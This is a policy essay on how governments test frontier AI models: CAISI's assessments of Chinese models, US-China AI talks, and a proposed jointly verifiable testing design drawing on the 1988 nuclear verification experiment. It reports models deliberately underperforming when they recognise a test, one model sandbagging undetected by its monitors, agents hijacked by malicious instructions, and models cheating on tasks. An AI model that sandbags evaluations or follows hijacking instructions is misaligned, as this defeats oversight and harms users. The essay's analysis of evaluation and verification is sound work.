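The US has the opposite arrangement, in which the government gets early access to models but developers take part voluntarily. The June order, number 14409, does not create a licence, a mandatory safety test or a government veto, and developers still decide when to release their models (WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026)). Agencies had 60 days to set up the process, and the White House had finalised the framework by 4 August (Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

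Whether a model counts as covered depends on classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase from the order quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. A model that was unusually good at biology but mediocre at hacking might therefore not qualify for the 30-day review. CAISI could still test it under its separate agreements with the companies.

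Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, together committing to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The developers' own commitment is weaker. They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices. A company that considers its present arrangements appropriate can therefore keep the promise without changing anything. The declaration also sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA says that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

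The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and was still open to new signatures. The version in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine, including Japan and the UK. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. If the findings include the number of attempts, the token limits and the treatment of refusals, outsiders could see whether two results are comparable.

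### Whether allies confirm one another

Matching results from several governments are weaker evidence if the governments are likely to make the same mistake.

Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 20% of the time. A flag from one institute multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 80 ÷ 20, or four. If a second institute also flags it, using an equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to the first's, the two flags together multiply the original odds by 16.

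Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the second institute repeats the first one's result because it uses the same questions or the same faulty grader. If the model is dangerous, the probability that the second institute confirms the first flag is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. If the model is harmless, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6. The second flag then multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by only 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and the two flags together multiply them by six.

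| Institutes that flag the model | Increase in the odds if all are independent | If each later one has a 50% chance of repeating the first | If all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 154 | 4 |

If there is a 50% chance of repetition, agreement among five institutes is only slightly stronger evidence than agreement between two independent ones. Nobody has measured how much testing by allied governments overlaps, but there is evidence that the overlap is large. A 2024 agreement allows the UK and US institutes to share research, model access and staff. The network's members used Inspect, which is available to anyone, in their first exercise. Companies set the terms of pre-release access, so two institutes may well receive the same version of a model with the same restrictions.

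The governments also have interests in common. In November 2026 the US and nine other countries signed a declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse (Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Six of the ten signatories belong to the testing network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Their shared interests give a country outside the alliance a reason to suspect their testers of slanting results, even though they don't show that the testers would do so. Agreement among the allies will not remove that suspicion.

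Shared methods weaken reassuring results the most. If two institutes use the same weak prompts, or if the model recognises the test and underperforms, both will find no dangerous capability and their agreement will look like confirmation. A shared finding that a model can do something is more reliable, especially in cybersecurity, although both institutes could count a success that the model obtained by cheating.

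Rerunning another team's test is worthwhile because it may reveal a bug, an unreported setting or an invented number. To check whether the test measures the right thing, however, the second team needs tasks that it wrote itself and kept from the first team until both had reported. The UK and US institutes came closer to this in 2024, when each ran its own tests on the same Claude model, than in a joint assessment with a single published verdict.

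Agreement between testers is also more convincing when their motives differ. The Commission can fine American AI companies, while the US administration wants to spare them regulation. If the two tested a model separately and agreed that it gave novices dangerous help, the result would be harder to dismiss than the same finding from CAISI and AISI, which have shared tests and staff since 2024. Likewise, a US institute's report of a serious danger is more convincing when the model is American than when it comes from a foreign competitor.

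## How the United States and China have received each other's assessments

CAISI is part of a government that wants American AI companies to win, and many of its public assessments cover those companies' Chinese competitors. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The plan also calls for CAISI to assess American systems, but much of that work happens before the systems are released and is not made public.

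### What CAISI found

| Published | Model | Compared with US models | Safeguards and security | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind on almost every benchmark | Much easier to jailbreak and hijack | Cost, political narratives, downloads |
| December 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | Behind on cyber and software tasks, even compared with older models | Not covered | Censorship, downloads |
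| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | "About 8 months" behind | Not covered | Cost |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Similar overall to a model released six months earlier | Mixed | The developer's finances |
| July 2026, with AISI | Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Well behind the best models on two cyber tests | Did not prevent attempted attacks | None |

For the first assessment, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's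 task.

Two months later, CAISI (2025) tested Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, both models scored 40%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. CAISI also found that Kimi repeated about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked questions in Chinese, and 7% in English.

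The May 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro produced the figure that people quote most easily, a lag of about eight months. To calculate it, CAISI treated models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It gave each model an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ, chosen to fit the results as closely as possible. The probability that a model solves a task is then:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

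CAISI rescales the ability scores so that each 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance. CAISI found that the American model closest to V4 Pro's level was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

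By that measure, the gap had narrowed when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its overall ability level with that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber ability level with that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its security results were also better than DeepSeek's had been. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried, and withstood automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones.

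UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on cyber tasks. The model scored 32% on ExploitBench, all of it partial credit. It wrote no full exploits for the 41 flaws, while the most capable models wrote 20 on average. On "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

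If Kimi K3 were as good as the American model that finished six of its ten attempts, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between none and 20 on ExploitBench.

The institutes called these results preliminary. They ran only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted, and they published four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error is wider than other models'. Small differences in such scores also deserve little weight, because GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's early July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later.

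### A weaker model can still be the more dangerous one

How the two countries' models compare in capability is a separate question from their risk of misuse. These capability tests used American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, a form unavailable to the public. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting exploits or attacks during the testing. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that blocks the request.

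GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when testers tried public jailbreaks. But it never refused to work on exploits in the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards, which stated no harmful purpose. CAISI also notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards. Jailbreak resistance therefore helps a company choose a model for its customers, but it is weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

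An eight-month lag may please officials who worry about competition with China, but it is also an estimate of how long the world has to prepare for misuse. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones" in April 2026, and Kimi K3 completed it in July. If that interval is typical, safeguards on closed models can delay access to a new cyber capability by a few months, after which people can download a model with similar abilities.

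None of these assessments had a control group, so none measured uplift. On biological misuse, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. The test recorded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct.

### How officials used the results

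In the announcement of the first DeepSeek assessment, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said "The report is clear that American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful in the report itself. According to MeriTalk, it warned that including a model did not imply endorsement or superiority "on any specific task or in general", and that the measurements had known methodological limitations.

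Lutnick combined findings about security with findings about performance. The results on hijacking and jailbreaks are a reason for caution about building products on those DeepSeek models. The results on mathematics and software engineering show that American models were better at those tasks at the time, which is a reason to buy them but not evidence that DeepSeek's models are dangerous. Readers who distrust his promotion of American models may also dismiss the security findings, which would matter just as much if DeepSeek were an American company.

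MeriTalk also misreported two of CAISI's figures. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, which means that DeepSeek's cost about 54% more. MeriTalk reported that DeepSeek's models cost 35% more. It also presented the 20% gap as general, though CAISI had given that figure for the two fields where the gap was largest.

CAISI's 2026 publications include no comparable statement from the commerce secretary, and some of their findings favour the Chinese models. V4 Pro, for example, was cheaper than its American comparison model on five of seven benchmarks.

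In the autumn of 2026, the US government also ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article contrasts the order with Microsoft's decision to offer one of DeepSeek's models to its cloud customers. The order does not show that CAISI's tests persuaded anyone, because the government may have had other reasons for it, such as worries about where its data goes.

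### Two months or eight

DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI agrees that the results suggest this. The two still disagree, mostly because they chose different tests, as a comparison with Opus 4.6 on CAISI's nine benchmarks shows.

| Benchmark | Subject | Public questions? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
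|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 97% | 92% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 95% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Yes | 96% | 94% |
| FrontierScience | Science | Yes | 74% | 72% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Yes | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Yes | 74% | 79% |
| PortBench | Software | No | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | No | 46% | 63% |
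| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Yes | 32% (estimated) | 46% |

V4 Pro matched or beat Opus 4.6 on the mathematics tests and came within two points of it on the science tests. It fell well behind on three benchmarks, two of which use questions that outsiders cannot see. CAISI wrote one of those two, PortBench.

Private questions keep models from learning the answers in training, and CAISI chose its whole set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. But a Chinese researcher who suspects that PortBench favours American models has no way to check. CAISI said in May that it planned to publish a detailed description, which would help, but not as much as publishing the questions.

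The hidden questions can't explain the whole gap, because V4 Pro was also 14 points behind on the public cyber benchmark, though that score is an estimate from part of the benchmark. Another possible explanation is that the mathematics tests had become too easy to separate the models, since both scored above 90% on all three. V4 Pro may really have been eight months behind at long software and cyber tasks and close to level at exam questions. A single ability score hides these differences and depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, which is reasonable but not the only defensible choice.

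CAISI tried to get good results from the Chinese models. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to check that it had set the models up properly. For GLM-5.2, it also used Z.ai's own prompt on the mathematics tests. Without that prompt, the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower.

The choice of American models for comparison can matter as much as the choice of questions. For its cost comparison with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that performed significantly worse or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This was a demanding comparison for DeepSeek because GPT-5.4 mini was the most cost-competitive American model, but a result based on one model is weak evidence about American prices in general. CAISI also counted only the tasks that both models solved.

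MeriTalk noted that the American models in CAISI's 2025 assessment did not include xAI's Grok, which MeriTalk says has produced misinformation and hateful language. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Including Grok might not have changed that result, because the test covered only that party's narratives. A Chinese institute could just as easily make American models look worse by counting how often GPT-5 repeats misleading claims by the US government, and both counts could be accurate.

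The safeguards tests are hard to compare for a different reason. For the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models as customers receive them, including any filters the developer had added, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without extra filters. This is the right comparison for anyone who plans to run GLM-5.2 on their own servers, including an attacker. It does not measure the safety of Z.ai's own service, and CAISI warns that tests of that service might give different results.

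### The Chinese case against American testing

*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026) makes the broader objection, which is about who decides which models are dangerous and who is allowed to look at them. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, accepts that advanced models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks.

Her main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company first offered only to selected institutions. She argues that the model was classified as potentially catastrophic mainly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and that outsiders could not easily tell how much of the assessment was the developer's own work. In her account, access then depended more on political alliances than on safety records, and terms such as "frontier threshold" came to protect certain companies and make export controls sound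 respectable. From Beijing's point of view, an evaluation system built around closed American models "cannot be separated from the interests of those companies".

Parts of CAISI's work fit this description. It measures how many months China trails the American frontier, and its parent agency describes it as a key element in advancing American leadership in AI. Even allied governments cannot count on access to models before release. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) recounts a September 2026 Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give AISI its latest model for pre-release testing.

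Other parts of the argument are weaker. Anthropic and AISI published separate test results for Mythos Preview, so readers could tell at least some of the developer's work from the outside testing. Dong doesn't compare the safety records of institutions that got access with those that didn't, so her claim about alliances is plausible but unproven. An institute's interests can influence which models it tests, which questions it asks and what its minister says afterwards, but they have much less influence on whether a program written by Kimi K3 takes control of a piece of software. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can check that result by running the model on the same 41 flaws.

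Several of CAISI's findings also went against the US government's interests, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. These findings deserve more trust than those that favor the United States.

Dong also writes that a Chinese promise of safety without outside checks would do little to reassure Washington, however sincere it was. She proposes that scientists from both countries and elsewhere design the checks together.

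Two statements by China's Commerce Ministry in 2026 were part of a dispute with the United States over distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In July, the ministry said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In September, it accused Washington of double standards and of trying to suppress competition, in response to American security agencies that had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. These statements are easy to mistake for replies to CAISI's tests, but neither is evidence about whether China accepts the finding that Kimi K3 wrote no full exploits.

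### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese researchers have also tested American models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The laboratory tested about 20 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using a framework it had developed with Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing. The framework has a yellow line for early warnings and a red line for unacceptable risks.

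No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. American companies had reached much the same conclusion about their own models that summer, in similar words. Concordia AI has since published its own monitoring reports, which compare dozens of Chinese, American and European models on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

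Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, took the Shanghai results seriously. He wrote in his newsletter *Import AI* that Chinese researchers were worried about the same dangers as Western ones and were getting similar results. The similarity is encouraging, but it is only weak evidence that the results are right, because researchers in both countries read the same papers and often use the same public benchmarks. The models in the Shanghai study are also long out of date, and none could have completed AISI's cyber range.

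A Chinese institute would struggle to produce the equivalent of CAISI's 2026 reports, because the two countries' leading models are available on very different terms.

| What a tester may want to do | Open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 | Closed model, such as GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Test it without the developer's consent | Yes | Only as a customer, if the company accepts the tester as one |
| Test it without the developer seeing the questions | Yes | Generally no, because the company's servers process them |
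| Remove the safeguards to measure full ability | Yes | Only with the company's help |
| Repeat the test on the same version years later | Yes | Only if the company keeps that version available |
| Test the service that ordinary users get | Only if the developer or another company offers one | Yes, with an account |

For its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the model's weights from a public website and ran them on cloud servers it controlled. For the capability tests in that report, it also needed versions of the American models without their usual system-level safeguards, which a Chinese institute is very unlikely to receive. A Chinese tester with an ordinary account would get refusals and could not easily tell whether the model was capable of the task.

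The weaknesses of Chinese models are therefore easier to find and publish than those of American closed models. A critic in Beijing can reasonably say that CAISI's comparisons depend on versions of American models that only the American side can check. But this imbalance arises because some models are open and others closed, not because of their nationality. OpenAI's gpt-oss, which CAISI included in its first DeepSeek assessment, has open weights, so a laboratory in Shanghai can test it as freely as CAISI tested GLM-5.2.

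China could also become less open. Two of its ministries have proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The ministries say the changes would still allow normal international exchanges.

### The talks between the two governments

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that the first two meetings produced several trade agreements and one agreement on better communication about AI risks.

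The United States and China held their first formal exchange on AI during their latest round of trade talks in the US. China's Commerce Ministry announced the discussion on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, both sides confirmed that they would hold a separate dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government "in November 2026", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

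The governments have not said publicly what would count as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two sides first define a major risk, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by mid-November there was still no public information about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

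Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, linked the dialogue to testing in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing methods would be useful but limited, because two governments can compare methods without testing each other's models or accepting each other's results. Bessent also speaks as a competitor. In September he said of the race with China that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", as quoted by Chen and Li.

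Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on guardrails, but reports that Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump used the wider summit to oppose global regulation of AI. He could oppose global rules and still accept a few bilateral ones, but neither government has published a text showing what he accepted.

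It is also unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. When a reporter asked in October about its date and whether senior officials would attend, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson referred the question to other departments, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, Gilad Abiri's Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the round as scheduled for that month. Abiri welcomed the incident channel but pointed out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system.

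## Designing a test that a rival state could accept

Suppose the United States and China both promised to keep strong safeguards on any model that gives beginners substantial help with biological weapons. Each would have a reason to report that its own models fall below that level, and would know that the other had one too. A sceptical government would want to know that the test measured the danger named in the promise, not something easier to measure, and that the model tested was the one people actually use. It would also want to know that nobody had tuned the model or picked the questions to get a particular answer, and that it would see the results even if the other government disliked them.

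CAISI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro meets only some of these conditions. Anyone can download the same model, but some of the questions are private. A Chinese reader also can't be sure that CAISI publishes everything it finds. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication while the government set up its new testing process. Two reports on Chinese models still came out in July, but outsiders don't know whether others went unpublished.

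### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear tests. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to check compliance and did not ratify it for 16 years. The US estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves recorded outside the country. *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods* (Lamb, 1988) reports the State Department's view that this method was accurate only to within a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion might look like anything from 75 to 300 kilotons. The Reagan administration preferred CORRTEX, which tracks the shock wave with a cable buried close to the bomb, and expected it to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, or about 115 to 195 kilotons for the same explosion.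 But CORRTEX required American staff and equipment at Soviet test sites, and the Soviet Union favoured seismic methods.

In 1987 the American and Soviet governments agreed to compare the two methods on one real explosion in each country. Twenty experts from each side visited the other's test site in January 1988, and the agreement that followed in May ran to 105 pages. Soviet scientists took measurements in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side could use both methods at both sites. Lab-to-Lab's *Joint Verification Experiment*, a history of cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories, credits the experiment with making ratification possible in 1990.

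The experiment had no independent measure of the true yield. The Soviet Union had first suggested that each side bring its own bomb to the other's site, so that the visitors would know roughly what yield to expect. In the final agreement, the two sides instead agreed to treat the reading from one of the CORRTEX cables as the true yield, although CORRTEX was one of the methods they were comparing. In Nevada, according to press reports that Lamb cites, the expected yield was about 140 kilotons, and American seismic data agreed with it. However, one American cable reading was slightly above 150 kilotons and the other slightly above 160. Lamb calculated that if the true yield was 140, cable readings this high should occur only about once in 300 times.

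On the day of the second explosion, the White House nevertheless declared that the experiments had demonstrated the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX (Reagan Library, 1988). An agreed rule for interpreting the readings would have made it harder for either government to announce success so quickly.

The experiment showed that each side could take measurements at the other's site without learning too much. For example, the electromagnetic pulse from an explosion can reveal details of a bomb's design, so American engineers built the CORRTEX recording equipment to avoid capturing it. But the experiment could not show whether either country was testing bombs in secret, because the cable method requires advance notice and weeks of preparation. A joint AI test would have the same limitation, since it would cover only the models that each state declared.

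The comparison with AI fails in other ways. Yield is a single physical quantity, and the two sides had agreed on the limit 14 years earlier, but nobody has a comparable unit for help with a biological weapon. A model may also do worse on purpose when it is being tested, which a bomb can't do. Testers with full access to a model could copy it, a risk that didn't arise when foreign scientists laid a cable beside a bomb. The governments owned the bombs, but the leading AI models belong to companies that might refuse to take part.

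### From the claim to the proof

Before running any test, the two governments would have to agree on the claim and the threshold. They have some common ground. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese documents from April 2024 or earlier and found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. But governments that agree a danger exists can still disagree about how much help from a model is too much. Either could cheat by insisting on a threshold just above its own best model's level. Naming a threshold also suggests what kind of attack a government fears it could not handle. According to Asia Society, the US plans to keep its new cyber benchmark classified for a similar reason.

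A threshold also needs a margin for error. As Lamb pointed out, if a country sets off bombs at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of all unbiased estimates will be above it. A model exactly at an AI threshold would likewise appear to cross it about half the time.

Writing the tests jointly would answer Dong Ting's objection that American institutions set the standards, but either side could still favour subjects in which its rival's models look dangerous. To reveal such bias, each side could write half the questions and publish the scores on each half separately. If the Chinese half is only harder, every model's score will fall by a similar amount, whereas a slanted half will affect American and Chinese models differently. One side could also hide code in the joint software to let its own models pass. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall,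 Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests developing such software in public and paying people to find flaws. The questions may expose more than any other part of the test, since a good question about weapons reveals what its author knows, so both sides would do better to write about harmless stand-ins.

The questions should also stay secret until the test. Before then, each side could publish a hash of its questions, which is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one word would change the hash, so if either side swapped questions after seeing the results, the other would find out when the file was opened. The hash reveals almost nothing about the questions, but it can't stop a government from secretly passing them to its own companies. The most convincing score for an American model would therefore be its score on the Chinese questions, and vice versa. Nobody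 should reuse questions that have passed through a developer's servers.

If both countries run the same test, each can check the other's work. A government that wants its own model to look harmless could use poor prompts, allow few attempts or set a low token limit. For tests of what a model can do alone, the two sides could agree to count the higher of their two scores, provided both had verified the successes. A government would then gain nothing by testing its own model poorly. However, each side might reveal its elicitation methods. Bucknall and colleagues consider these particularly sensitive, because a technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test can also make the model more useful elsewhere.

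A laboratory in a third country could run the test if neither side would admit the other's staff. But the laboratory might hold both sides' questions and models, so one theft could expose them all, and either government could pressure the host to change or delay a result. A neutral host may also be hard to find. Singapore has experience from the allied network's joint exercises, but China isn't a member of that network and might not consider Singapore neutral.

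The two sides would also need proof of which model they had tested. With an open-weight model, each could download the weights and compare fingerprints. The developer of a closed model could publish a fingerprint of its weights and, in principle, use a zero-knowledge proof to show mathematically that the answers came from those weights, without revealing them. But producing such a proof for a large model has so far required much more computing power than running the model. Specialised chips could instead sign a record of what they ran, but a Chinese inspector might not trust chips designed by American companies.

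Even a perfect proof would not stop a company from submitting a weak model and selling a stronger one. Inspectors would need to send the same prompts to the public service and compare the answers. They would also have to record the tools and instructions the model had.

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn about its hardware and security. Bucknall and colleagues see a possible solution in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, using only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. The observed country can inspect the aircraft first. The equivalent for AI might be a testing program that both sides had inspected and that could send out only the final scores.

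### An example of a two-country trial

A trial of a harmless laboratory task would avoid most of these risks. Suppose the two governments want to test the claim that beginners with AI models and the internet complete a practical biology task at least 1.5 times as often as beginners with the internet alone. The task might be to get yeast to produce a coloured pigment. Suppose also that in a pilot study, about 30% of beginners complete it within eight weeks without a model.

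One group could use two open-weight models, one American and one Chinese, so that a worrying result would not embarrass only one country. Open weights would also avoid the politically difficult step of requesting access to a closed model. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and they advise keeping such access off the agenda. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to assess a model's safety, but officials in Washington can easily take this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology, according to Asia Society.

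Each country recruits 400 people with biology degrees but no laboratory experience and assigns half to each group. Before recruiting anyone, the organisers publish the same plan in both countries. It gives the claim, the fingerprints of both models, the definition of success, the planned analysis and the publication date.

So that neither side can influence the random assignment, each chooses a secret number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and a computer program combines them to assign the participants. Observers from each country spend the eight weeks in the other's laboratory, checking that the internet-only group's devices block AI tools and that staff don't give either group hints. Staff from the other country also judge the samples blind, as Active Site's staff did.

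Both sides receive all the data from the AI trial on the same day, and either may publish it a month later. In 1988 the American and Soviet governments exchanged data less than two weeks after the nuclear test in Nevada. If one government withdraws from the AI trial, the other may publish whatever it has.

The claim holds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio is above 1.5 and fails if the whole interval is below 1.5. Otherwise, the trial is inconclusive. The first three rows of the table combine the two countries' results, and all the figures are invented.

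| Success with internet only | Success with models | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | What the governments agreed it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 2.0 (1.7 to 2.4) | The claim holds, and both governments review safeguards on models of this ability |
| 30% | 45% | 1.5 (1.2 to 1.8) | The models help, but a larger trial must settle whether they help enough to support the claim |
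| 30% | 35% | 1.2 (0.95 to 1.4) | The claim fails, and neither government cites these models as evidence for it |
| 30% in both countries | 60% in one, 33% in the other | 2.0 in one, 1.1 in the other | There is no joint verdict until the two sides have investigated the difference |

In the third case, each country's own data would give an interval of about 0.88 to 1.55. Neither could therefore conclude that the claim had failed without the other's data, which gives both a reason to finish the trial. In the last case, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.2% of the time. Other possible explanations are that the models work better in one language, the participants differed, or someone cheated. For example, a government could secretly recruit people with laboratory training, who might succeed with or without a model. Observers couldn't check everyone's past, but a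 short practical test at the start would catch some of these recruits.

At Active Site's cost per participant, the trial would cost about $10 million. Choosing the organisers might be harder than paying for it. CAISI is a government agency, but its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does no testing itself, according to Asia Society. A member that tests models, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, would probably have to take part instead.

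Success in this trial would show that both governments could accept a result about beginners doing one harmless task. It would provide weaker evidence about weapons and none about experts.

### Objections to joint testing

A rival could learn from shared tests how to build the capability that both sides fear. According to Bucknall and colleagues, a numerical test of a dangerous ability can guide someone who is trying to develop it. The problem is particularly serious in cybersecurity, where a range that automatically scores each attack could also be used to train a model to attack. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is easier on shared protocols and verification methods than on evaluations. The yeast trial would reveal little, but the risk grows as a test comes closer to a real weapon. A joint programme may therefore have to use less realistic tests than those each government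 runs in secret.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, and a government could ask a company to train this behaviour into a model. Testers who have the weights could train the model further on similar tasks, which may bring out a hidden ability. They could also compare its answers in the trial with its answers to similar questions from ordinary users. Neither check is certain to work, so joint tests would be more reliable for showing that a model is dangerous than for showing that it is not.

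The objection that results expire within months is strong when a government is deciding whether to allow a new release. Active Site's trial was too slow for that, and a joint trial would take even longer because two governments would have to negotiate the design. But people can keep using an open-weight model after newer ones appear, so a result about it stays relevant longer.

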